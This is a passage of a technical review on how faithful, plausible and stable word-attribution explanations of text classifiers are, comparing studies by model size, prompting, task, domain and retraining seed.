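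The earlier study *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) examined faithfulness and plausibility instead of stability. It applied LIME to four sizes of the encoder DeBERTaV3, using 100 texts from each of MNLI, e-SNLI and CoS-e (common-sense questions with five possible answers). Overlap is the Jaccard similarity between LIME's top words and the words that people marked. MNLI has no such markings, so overlap can't be computed for it.

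| Parameters | Layers | Comprehensiveness, MNLI | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness, CoS-e | Overlap, e-SNLI | Overlap, CoS-e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 12 | 0.785 | 0.726 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| 44 million | 6 | 0.817 | 0.724 | 0.316 | 0.259 | 0.231 |
| 86 million | 12 | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.356 | 0.254 | 0.235 |
| 304 million | 24 | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.391 | 0.256 | 0.230 |

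The largest model has the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset, while overlap with people's choices hardly changes with size. But the standard errors are between 0.018 and 0.027, so the difference between the smallest and largest models is clearly larger than chance only on CoS-e. For contradictions, comprehensiveness rises with size on MNLI, from 0.81 to 0.94, but falls on e-SNLI, from 0.81 to 0.76. It does not rise for the other two MNLI labels.

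These are also raw scores, and Edin and colleagues have shown that comparing raw scores across models is misleading. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's initial predicted probability, so a more confident model can score higher without having a better explanation. On CoS-e, accuracy rose only from 33 to 38 per cent, but the predicted probabilities may have risen more.

A model can become more accurate by using words that people wouldn't mark, so the flat overlap doesn't establish Heyen and colleagues' conclusion that LIME's explanations don't match what the larger models do internally. They also found this conclusion hard to reconcile with the rise in comprehensiveness, and suggested that this metric may not suit natural language inference. For example, removing the important words from a "neutral" sentence pair may leave another neutral pair.

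Across model families, reliability shows no steady trend with size. The table averages Basu and Chakraborty's win rates for attention across four English datasets. A win rate of 50 per cent means the explanation does no better than random words. Instruction-tuned models have been trained further to follow users' requests.

| Model | Parameters | Instruction-tuned | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
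|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | No | 60 | 58 |
| LFM2 | 2.6 billion | No | 55 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Yes | 67 | 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | Yes | 76 | 73 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | Yes | 66 | 64 |
| DeepSeek | 7 billion | Yes | 65 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | No | 60 | 63 |

With deletion, instruction tuning predicts the result better than size does. All four instruction-tuned models do better than the other three, while the smallest and largest models have the same average. With replacement, the pattern is less clear because Llama 3.1 overtakes two of the tuned models. Basu and Chakraborty also suspect that instruction tuning helps, at least on sentiment, but they didn't test any model both with and without it.

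Individual models differ much more than the averages do. On e-SNLI with deletion, gradient explanations had a win rate of 97 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 30 per cent for GPT-2. Both are decoders, so knowing that a model is a decoder doesn't help a user much in predicting how faithful an explanation will be. Encoders vary too, with different normalised scores for BERT and RoBERTa in Edin and colleagues' study. Kamp and colleagues found that ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger encoder than BERT, doesn't necessarily have less biased explanations.

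### Fine-tuning, prompting and the wording of the prompt

How people adapt a model to a task can affect the reliability of its explanations as much as which model they start with. Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* by adapting BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large both through ordinary fine-tuning and through prompts. In one prompted version for classifying tweets, the tweet is followed by "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible". Most of the prompted versions also adjust the model's parameters.

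Zhou and colleagues varied the number of training examples from eight to the full dataset, on tweets and e-SNLI. With few examples, the prompted models' explanations were more plausible than those of the fine-tuned models. With many examples, there was no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompted models learn the task from fewer examples. If so, the comparison with few examples is partly between a model that has learned the task and one that hasn't.

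Faithfulness showed a different pattern from plausibility. With Shapley sampling, explanations of the fine-tuned models were more faithful than those of the prompted models at every training size. Attention-based explanations of the prompted models were the least faithful of all. So a user with eight examples might get more plausible explanations from prompting but more faithful ones from fine-tuning.

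Zhou and colleagues then compared RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, with Vicuna, a decoder with 13 billion. Both had eight examples. Vicuna received them in the prompt, while RoBERTa used them to adjust a small subset of its parameters. The study explained 100 test texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Model | Plausibility: attention | Plausibility: Integrated Gradients | Plausibility: Shapley sampling | Faithfulness: attention | Faithfulness: Integrated Gradients | Faithfulness: Shapley sampling |
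|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tweets | Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| e-SNLI | RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| e-SNLI | Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Higher plausibility scores and lower faithfulness scores are better. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve in the 2020 study's masking test, divided by the largest possible area. An actual area of zero would mean that the model failed even before any words were masked, so the figures are presumably differences from the result for the words that people marked, as in the paper's other faithfulness plots.

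With all three methods, RoBERTa's explanations are more faithful on tweets and Vicuna's are more faithful on e-SNLI. Kamp and colleagues see no clear effect of size in these results, which seems right. The study can't show an effect of architecture either, because the models also differ in size and in how the examples were used. Vicuna's attention was less plausible than RoBERTa's on both datasets, but the most plausible explanations from either model were Vicuna's with Shapley sampling.

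For a prompted model, the wording of the instructions can affect the result. Basu and Chakraborty tried five prompts with GPT-2 on SST-2, and attention's win rate ranged from 43 to 73 per cent, a wider range than that of the model averages in the previous table. With the standard prompt, GPT-2's accuracy was 52 per cent, barely better than the 50 or so expected from guessing. The most accurate prompt reached 74 per cent accuracy and had a win rate of 60 per cent. A study that gives each model only one prompt may therefore attribute the effect of the prompt to the model.

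### Which sizes have researchers tested?

Together, these studies cover models from 22 million to 70 billion parameters, but the coverage is uneven. The comparison of DeBERTa sizes stops at 304 million, and Basu and Chakraborty's models run from 1.5 to 8 billion. Only Zhang and colleagues compare classification explanations for two sizes of one family above that, and they measured stability, not faithfulness. (Huang and Chan ran part of their faithfulness comparison on the 70-billion version of Llama, but their scores aren't comparable across models.)

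Size also limits which methods researchers can use. Basu and Chakraborty left out Integrated Gradients for models with 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory. Heyen and colleagues needed 35 minutes to explain 100 CoS-e questions with LIME on the smallest DeBERTa and over four and a half hours on the largest. Results for large models therefore come mostly from attention, simple gradients and occlusion, so comparing small and large models across studies often means comparing different methods too.

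Only methods that query the model work on closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) applied one such method to GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. It reports that models with higher factual accuracy had better attributions, with a correlation of about 0.80. But with only three models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 40 per cent of the time. The measure of attribution quality also gives higher scores for highlighting words that are relevant in meaning, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

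Users can also ask a closed model to explain itself in words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that these explanations become more faithful as models get larger, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) suggests that this trend no longer holds above a modest level of capability.

Occlusion works best when the model's interface returns probabilities. If it returns only a label, occlusion can detect only the words whose removal changes that label. A long review may have no such word, in which case every word gets the same score. Users could remove several words at a time, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, but each query would still return only a label, so they would need many more queries to rank the words.

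## How does the task change how reliable explanations are?

Changing the task changes several things at once. The texts may be longer or come in pairs. A few words may indicate the label, or the evidence may be spread over whole sentences. One of the labels may mean only that something is absent, as "not hate speech" does. The texts may also resemble the training data or differ from it.

Earlier results hint that these properties matter. Film reviews had the lowest scores in the 2020 study, and encoders' top words changed most often on long reviews. Explanation methods also agreed less on text pairs than on single texts for an LSTM, but not for DistilBERT. None of these comparisons changed only one property, and the experiments that come closest to doing so mostly use artificial tasks.

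### Ten-word sentences about John and James

Loncour and colleagues studied how the task affects retraining stability. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 encoders with identical settings but different seeds. They kept only models with similar accuracy and texts on which those models agreed. They explained the predictions with LRP, which uses no random sampling, so any variation had to come from the models. They measured stability as the mean correlation between individual explanations and the mean explanation.

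The first dataset contained 10,000 sentences of ten words each. Each sentence included either "John" or "James", and the name determined the sentence's class. The second dataset contained the same sentences with their words shuffled. Loncour and colleagues compared 100 models per dataset, all with perfect accuracy, on 80 texts.

With the words in normal order, stability was almost perfect, and LRP gave high relevance only to the name. Shuffling the words lowered stability slightly, though the difference was significant for all texts except one. Loncour and colleagues suspect that transformers capture weak relations between words that should have no effect, and that LRP detects them through attention.

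This test is well controlled because both datasets use the same words and labels. But the name alone determines the label, so a model can ignore word order. Order could matter much more in a task where the label partly depends on it.

### When the evidence is a missing word

In the next experiment, "John" still marked one class, but a random word replaced "James" in the other. A model could identify the second class only by the absence of "John". Stability for that class fell to about 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two individual models.

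It isn't obvious what a good explanation would look like when the task is to detect that a word is missing. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever a text doesn't contain "John". Deleting any word from such a text leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion and Shapley values are 0 for every word. These values are faithful but uninformative. They also have no stability score, because a correlation is undefined when every value is the same. If LRP works as Bogaert and colleagues describe it, its relevance scores must sum to 1 at every level, so it can't give every word a score of 0.

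Part of the fall in stability may come from how stability is measured. Suppose "John" gets a relevance of 1, the other nine words get 0, and retraining adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every word's relevance. Each model's relevance scores then correlate at about 0.95 with the mean of the other models' scores. If "John" also gets 0 and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0, although no word's relevance varies more between models.

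The measured 0.7 is well above 0, so the models did share a pattern. The most relevant words were usually at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word. This looks more like a preference for certain positions than evidence about the label. The random words also made some sentences incoherent, which could increase the relevance assigned to nearby words. Loncour and colleagues tried deleting the name instead, but then sentence length revealed the label.

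One way to reveal that an output depends on a word's absence is to explain the same output on a text that contains the word. If the output is "no John", its score is low for a sentence with "John", and an attribution method that keeps signs should give the name a large negative score. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose this in *What is Missing?* for image classifiers, which can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. They warn that a negative score can also be noise. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) instead lists what must be absent for the prediction to hold, much as a doctor might mention that a patient has no chills. With text, any word in the vocabulary is a candidate for that list.

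Missing evidence also distorts faithfulness scores. If a model answers "neutral" whenever it has little evidence, neutral sentence pairs get poor comprehensiveness scores and excellent sufficiency scores, whichever words an explanation picks. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found a similar effect when scoring human rationales on e-SNLI. The three labels were equally common, but the model had learned a strong bias towards "neutral", which contributed to the differences in faithfulness scores between labels.

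### Scientific abstracts against French news

The third experiment compared two real tasks, and this is where Loncour and colleagues found their largest effect:

| | arXiv abstracts | Press articles |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Astrophysics, mathematics | News, opinion |
| Language | English | French |
| Model | RoBERTa | CamemBERT |
| Average length in tokens | 148 | 339 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | About 96% |

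The French articles come from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. Stability differed significantly between the two tasks. It also differed between news and opinion, which Loncour and colleagues take as confirmation that the class effect exists outside artificial sentences. That is plausible. Bogaert and colleagues cite work that treats objective writing as writing without marks of subjectivity, so news articles would contain little for an explanation to highlight. But news and opinion articles differ in many other ways that could also affect stability.

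Loncour and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks to vocabulary. Words typical of astrophysics rarely occur in number theory, whereas telling opinion from news requires more attention to how words relate. They acknowledge that text length and language could also contribute. The tasks also used different models, CamemBERT and RoBERTa, which were pre-trained on different data, so the gap might have appeared even if the tasks had been equally hard.

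The paper ranks the effect of word order as smallest, class as medium and task as largest, but the experiments behind this ranking are not directly comparable. The first two each changed one property of ten-word sentences in which one word decides the label. The third changed at least five properties of much longer texts, so a larger effect is unsurprising. The paper also gives no numerical size for the task effect. Fine-tuning one multilingual encoder on both tasks and cutting the articles to the length of the abstracts would remove two of the differences, and translating the abstracts into French would remove a third.

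### Longer texts need more computation

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) examined text length with the model held fixed. They used one BERT model fine-tuned for Yelp reviews and another for natural language inference (MNLI), chose 500 texts from each dataset, and explained every text five times. The random seed affects only which words the explanation method switches off, so the results don't measure whether explanations stay stable when a model is retrained. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction.

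| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 random orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

With 200 samples on Yelp, two runs shared only about one of their top five words. Within both datasets, the correlation fell as texts got longer, and it had already fallen considerably by 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer text contains many more short phrases that could matter, so a fixed number of samples is more likely to miss some of them. KernelSHAP also has to estimate a score for each of the roughly 150 tokens in a Yelp review from just 200 outputs.

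The last row suggests that text length is only part of the problem. Shapley sampling makes more model calls for longer texts, and its correlation was higher on Yelp than on MNLI. Users may avoid much of the loss by increasing the number of samples with text length, but the explanations then take longer to compute. KernelSHAP took 3.5 seconds per Yelp review with 200 samples and about two minutes with 8,000.

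The planted-word experiment by Bastings and colleagues supports this, and it tests whether the scores are right rather than just repeatable. The researchers planted the same kinds of shortcut in SST-2 and IMDB. Both datasets contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, but IMDB texts are about ten times longer. The table gives the share of planted tokens that LIME ranked at the top.

| Model | Shortcut | SST-2, 100 samples | IMDB, 100 samples | SST-2, 3,000 samples | IMDB, 3,000 samples |
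|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Single token | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | Token in context | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| LSTM | Ordered pair | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Single token | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Token in context | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BERT | Ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

On average, the longer reviews lower LIME's score by 0.17 with 100 samples and by less than 0.07 with 3,000. Sampling can't be the only reason scores fall on longer reviews, because gradient saliency with the L2 norm uses no samples, and its score for BERT with the token-in-context shortcut still fell from 0.99 on SST-2 to 0.87 on IMDB.

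The same table also shows how the reliability of explanations depends on the rule that links words to labels. Within one column, the three rows for each model share the same reviews and architecture, and only the planted rule changes. LIME finds single tokens almost perfectly given enough samples, but does worse when the label depends on two tokens together. This gives some support to Loncour and colleagues' explanation for the arXiv result, although they measured retraining stability and this experiment measured faithfulness.

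Short texts may cause problems for both explanation methods and the metrics used to evaluate them. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) argues that LIME is less faithful on short texts because it can make too few altered copies. A five-word text has only 32 possible subsets of words, so taking more samples than that only produces duplicates. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found that as an explanation included more words, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rose almost together on datasets averaging 18 and 36 tokens per text, but separated on datasets averaging 305 and 365. It suggests that tokens in short texts take in more of their context, so that removing or keeping them has similar effects. It did not test length separately from other differences between the datasets.

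### Reviews of unfamiliar things

Classifiers are often used on texts unlike their training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected explanations to be less faithful on such texts. They fine-tuned BERT on six review datasets in two groups: SST (the source of SST-2), IMDB and Yelp in one, and Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods in the other. They tested each model on its own dataset and, without further training, on the other two in its group. To explain the predictions, they used attention, attention multiplied by its gradient (*scaled attention*), Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, as well as random scores.

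Their faithfulness scores are normalised, but not in the same way as normalised AOPC. Let p be the probability of the predicted label for the full text, $p_{-R}$ the probability without the top-ranked words, $p_R$ the probability with only those words, and $p_0$ the probability when every embedding is zero. Apart from a rule that limits extreme values, the scores are

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{p - p_{-R}}{p - p_0}, \qquad \text{NormSuff} = \frac{p_R - p_0}{p - p_0}$$

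Higher is better for both. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each over the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

Dividing by the total drop corrects for a model's confidence on an empty text, but not for how concentrated the evidence is. In Edin and colleagues' example of two linear models, both outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all features are removed, so this normalisation would leave the perfect explanations' scores unchanged at 0.75 and 0.90. It also fails for a default class, where $p_0$ is close to $p$, because the divisor is then close to zero.

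Many explanations unexpectedly scored better on unfamiliar texts. For the model trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. But the scores of random explanations also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLIFT's lead stayed at 0.04. Scores apparently rose only because the model's output was easier to disturb on unfamiliar texts.

Random scores also explain most of what is surprising in the other results. In the published figures, comprehensiveness is higher on the unfamiliar dataset than on the model's own in 41 of the 60 combinations of method, model and unfamiliar dataset. If we subtract the random score first, it is higher in only 21, lower in 31 and level in 8. Sufficiency is higher in only 21 even without that correction. So the results show neither a general improvement nor a uniform decline in explanations on unfamiliar texts. Chrysostomou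 and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend always reporting a random baseline.

A later study, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), used the same pairs of datasets and normalised scores but found that explanations were more faithful on familiar texts, except for Yelp. Test texts can also come from a different period than the training data. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) compared eight attribution methods on six classification tasks and found that faithfulness rose with some methods and fell with others. An attention-based method was the most consistent.

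Most of these comparisons change the texts as well as their distance from the training data. SST sentences average 17 tokens and IMDB reviews about 250, so comparing results on the two also tests the effect of length. Chrysostomou and Aletras avoid this in an additional experiment by comparing explanations of the same texts from models trained on different datasets. For example, in "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend", the model trained on pantry reviews focuses on "delicious", while the models trained on music-related reviews focus on "good" and "would recommend".

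Integrated Gradients' explanations changed least between models. On IMDB reviews, 61 per cent of the words it ranked in the top tenth were the same for an IMDB model and a Yelp model, compared with 21 per cent for scaled attention and 10 per cent for random scores. However, scaled attention had the best faithfulness scores throughout. Greater agreement between models doesn't necessarily make a method better, since the two models may rely on different words.

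### Film reviews and hate speech

Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, compared IMDb reviews with tweets labelled as hate speech or not. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa separately on each dataset and tested each model on the same kind of text, so the study compares two tasks, although they describe it as a test of domain shift.

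The study masked the one, three or five highest-ranked tokens in 200 texts per dataset and measured the average change in each model's confidence. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Method | IMDb, 1 token | Hate speech, 1 token | IMDb, 5 tokens | Hate speech, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 19.9 | 15.4 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Attention | 12.4 | 9.1 | 29.9 | 22.4 |

SHAP scored higher than attention for every model on both datasets. This is the study's firmest result because both methods explain the same models and the test removes the same number of tokens for each. Both methods scored lower on hate speech. Firmawan and Darnoto suggest this is because slang, ambiguity and dependence on context spread the evidence over more words.

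The comparison between the datasets is much weaker. The scores are not normalised, there is no random baseline, and each model has only one seed. Masking five tokens mattered less in the tweets than in the reviews, even though five tokens are about 24 per cent of an average tweet and only 2 per cent of an average review. This could be because the models label tweets as harmless by default. Only 5.8 per cent of the tweets are labelled as hate speech, and a model with that default will keep predicting it after a few words are masked.

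The four models were also right only 85 to 91 per cent of the time, while a classifier that always answered "not hate" would be right 94.2 per cent of the time. The study describes its F1 scores as macro F1, which counts both labels equally. DeBERTa's reported F1 is 0.898, but macro F1 can't exceed about 0.76 with 91.3 per cent accuracy and so few hateful tweets. Either the study used a different average or its test set had a different mix of labels.

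Firmawan and Darnoto also wrote 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", to test whether explanations stay consistent across domains. They define consistency as the correlation between the SHAP and attention rankings, which should give one number per model. But they report two, which for BERT are 0.61 for SHAP and 0.44 for attention. It is unclear what these numbers compare, so we can't conclude from them that consistency falls when the domain changes.

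### Which properties have researchers isolated?

| Task property | Closest test | What it measured | What else could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Loncour and colleagues: the same words, shuffled | Retraining stability | Order was irrelevant to the label |
| A missing marker | Loncour and colleagues: a random word instead of "James" | Retraining stability | Some sentences became incoherent |
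| How words give the label away | Bastings and colleagues: different planted rules in the same dataset | Faithfulness | The rules used one or two tokens |
| Text length | Yang and colleagues: short and long texts, same model | Stability between runs of one method | Longer texts may differ in content |
| Distance from training data | Chrysostomou and Aletras: the same texts, models trained on different data | Overlap between explanations | The training sets differed in size |

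The first three tests changed the property deliberately. Yang and colleagues sorted existing texts by length, which gives weaker evidence, and the models trained on different reviews differ in more than how far those reviews are from the test texts. These tests don't isolate the effect of having two texts instead of one, because the LSTM that showed this effect also used a different architecture for pairs.

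Studies have suggested other reasons why reliability differs between datasets: the distinctive vocabulary of arXiv abstracts, the slang and ambiguity of tweets, and the greater mixing of context in short texts. These reasons remain unconfirmed because each study compared whole datasets and did not vary the proposed property by itself.

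## When explanations vary, is the model or the method the cause?

Retraining a classifier with a different seed can change its explanations even when its predictions stay the same, and Loncour and colleagues found that the size of the change depends on the task. The model may be the cause, because a good explanation has to change if the retrained model relies on different words. The method may also be the cause, if it explained at least one of the two models wrongly. Some experiments point to the model and others to the method, but most can't fully separate the two.

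### Two models can agree for different reasons

Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" always appear together in the training reviews. One model learns to output 1 whenever a review contains "superb", and another learns to do so whenever it contains "brilliant". The two models therefore give identical outputs on every training review. For "Superb, brilliant, funny", the correct scores are (1, 0, 0) for the "superb" model and (0, 1, 0) for the "brilliant" model, which have a Pearson correlation of −0.5. A method that gave (0.5, 0.5, 0) for both models would have perfect retraining stability, but its scores would be wrong for both models.

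Deleting "superb" from the review lowers only the "superb" model's output. Two models can therefore work differently even if they are equally accurate or assign identical labels to every available text. Implementation invariance requires that models computing the same function get the same explanation. It doesn't apply to this pair, because the two models respond differently to a text that contains only one of the words.

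The explanation method can also cause variation. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so their scores can change between two runs on the same model. A method without sampling can still make systematic errors, such as scoring the first word of a text too highly, and these errors may differ between models.

### Adding noise to the outputs

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the model. A change to the input passes through both, so either could make the explanation unstable. They therefore left the input unchanged and added random noise to the model's output probabilities. If the explanations still changed, the method would be the cause.

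Tang and colleagues used LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling to explain a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on IMDB, SST-2, AG News and TREC, a set of short questions of six types. They added noise to the models' outputs and, for comparison, to the word embeddings, choosing the amounts so that both kinds of noise led to similar accuracy. As the embedding noise grew, Kendall's tau between the original and new explanations fell. With output noise, neither tau nor the overlap of the top five words changed, however strong the noise. They conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

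But these methods may have been unable to fail the test. In the paper's formula, each label k gets one noise value ε_k, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If the same noise values apply to the original text and to all the altered copies z that the method creates, then

$$\tilde{P}(k \mid z) = \frac{P(k \mid z) + \varepsilon_k}{1 + \sum_j \varepsilon_j}$$

because the original probabilities already sum to 1. The noise adds the same constant to every output and divides every output by the same number.

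Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, prove that LIME's explanations are linear in the model's output once it has enough samples. If β^f is the list of scores for model f, then

$$\beta^{f+g} = \beta^f + \beta^g$$

Shapley values have the same property. Both methods also give every word a score of 0 when the output is constant. The added constant therefore doesn't affect the scores, and the division scales them all by the same factor.

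Take the earlier classifier with Shapley values of (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), and add noise of 0.1 to "positive" and 0.15 to "negative". The divisor is 1.25, so the scores become (0.28, 0.28, 0.24), in the same order as before. The order would survive any amount of noise that keeps the divisor positive, even if the scores were a poor explanation of the model. (Noise as strong as in the experiment should sometimes make the divisor negative and reverse the order. Tang and colleagues report no sign of this, so their software may not have followed the formula exactly.)

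All the altered copies probably shared the same noise. Different noise for each copy would have been a real test, but the results would then be implausibly good. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1, and LIME used 200 copies. If each word is missing from half of the copies and all copies count equally, different noise for each copy gives each score a random error of about 0.14. In a 19-word SST-2 sentence whose scores add up to 1, the average score is only about 0.05, so errors of that size would have scrambled the ranking.

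Tang and colleagues also simulated LIME's regression for texts of 20 to 40 words and calculated its *condition number*, which measures how much the regression can magnify errors in the outputs. It was mostly below 13, and they consider anything below 30 stable. This is better evidence for LIME than the noise test, but only for short texts. IMDB reviews average 268 words, so with 200 copies LIME may have to estimate more scores than it has outputs.

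Running a method twice on the same model is a more direct test. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, KernelSHAP's rankings varied a lot between runs. The model hadn't changed, so the method caused all of that variation.

More samples reduce this kind of noise. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, as the number of samples grows, LIME's scores converge to values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. More samples therefore don't remove the effect of the settings. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score when LIME's width setting is about 0.1 and a positive score when it is above 0.2.

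The drop in tau with embedding noise doesn't show that the model is the cause either. The noise changes the model's input and may change which words affect the output. If it does, a faithful explanation would have to change, but an unfaithful one might change too.

### Retraining only the top of the model

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models that differed only in the random starting values of their output layers. They trained one pair for each combination of four models (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets (financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB and short biographies labelled by profession). The two models in each pair gave the same label to 88 to 98 per cent of the texts, and the study compared explanations only for those texts.

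It also compared each trained model with an "untrained" copy that had new random output layers but kept the trained model's encoder. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity, in per cent, between the top quarter of tokens in each pair of explanations. Two random selections would score about 14.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, L2 | 68 | 69 |
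| SmoothGrad, L2 | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Explanations of the two trained models can differ greatly even when the models predict the same label. Both labelled an SST-2 sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. Gradient saliency's six top tokens for one model included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while those for the other included "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn".

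Two models can agree on most labels and still compute different functions, as the "superb" and "brilliant" models show. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless call such models almost functionally equivalent and say their explanations should therefore match. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for any two models that compute the same function, apart from small numerical errors, so when its scores clearly differ, the functions must differ somewhere. But they might differ only at the in-between embeddings that correspond to no real text, which wouldn't affect how the models respond to words.

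KernelSHAP uses only real tokens and a stand-in for missing ones, but it draws random samples, so its scores can change between runs on the same model. Zafar and colleagues used a little over 2,000 samples per text and didn't report how large this change was. Yang and colleagues found considerable differences between runs with a similar number of samples, so sampling noise may account for much of the variation that looks like an effect of retraining.

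The comparison with untrained models raises more doubts about gradients. Gradient saliency was as similar between a trained and an untrained model as between two trained ones, which suggests that its rankings depended little on what the output layers had learned. *Sanity checks* of this kind come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which illustrates the idea with f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient of this function is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights has to change the explanation.

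The gradients may still have been correct. The trained and untrained models had the same encoder, and even the two trained models shared most of theirs, because Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned at most the last two encoder layers. If the encoder largely determines how sensitive the output is to each token, the gradients should be similar. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomised the layers of BERT itself, and explanations from Integrated Gradients changed considerably.

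The L2 norm may also hide differences because it discards signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites a finding that Integrated Gradients fails a similar test without signs but passes with them. Keeping the signs would have shown whether a word that counted for a label in the trained model counted against it in the untrained one.

Zafar and colleagues found that explanations of untrained models were better than random, and they count this as another failure. With BERT on SST-2, the untrained model changed its label after they removed 26 per cent of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49 per cent in random order. But a model with random output layers still responds to some words more than others, and a good method should find those words. The result is better read as evidence that a high faithfulness score doesn't show whether a model has learned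 its task.

### Retraining the whole model

Retraining can change explanations much more when every layer is free to change. In a study first published in French in 2023, Bogaert and colleagues compared 100 CamemBERT models trained to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their accuracy ranged from 95.4 to 96.6 per cent. For two short news texts on which the models agreed, the correlation between explanations from different models was only about 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. Among the 50 most accurate models, the correlations were slightly higher, at 0.18 and 0.47, so differences in accuracy don't explain the variation.

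One example concerns a parliamentary motion about recognising a state. With two of the seeds, the explanations highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks. With another, they highlighted nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three models correctly labelled the text as news. A developer who saw only one of these explanations might conclude that the classifier recognises news by style or by subject matter, depending on the seed.

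The study used LRP, so none of this variation comes from random sampling. But the variation does not show that the models used different words, because LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function. Some of the variation could instead reflect how each network computes its output internally. Bogaert and colleagues leave open whether LRP's explanations are unfaithful. They suggest that one score per word may be too simple to explain such a complex model, and propose checking whether smaller models have more stable explanations.

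A logistic regression trained on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives, served as a contrast. Its training always reaches the same solution, so its explanations don't vary. But it was only 88.9 per cent accurate, and its stability can't be used to judge the explanation method, because training can produce only one model.

A 2025 experiment by Bogaert and colleagues comes closer to isolating the model's effect. They kept the task and LRP the same but trained one set of models with the encoder frozen, so only the output layers could change. The explanations became much more stable. For a 51-word text, the top seven words for each of 100 frozen models all came from the same ten words, whereas the top words for the fully fine-tuned models together covered most of the text.

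Freezing the encoder probably makes the explanations more alike in large part because it makes the models more alike. But all the frozen models have exactly the same encoder, so a method that mostly reflects the encoder would also give them similar explanations, whatever their output layers had learned. Zafar and colleagues' gradient results suggest that this can happen, but they don't show that it happens with LRP.

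### Models with nothing to learn

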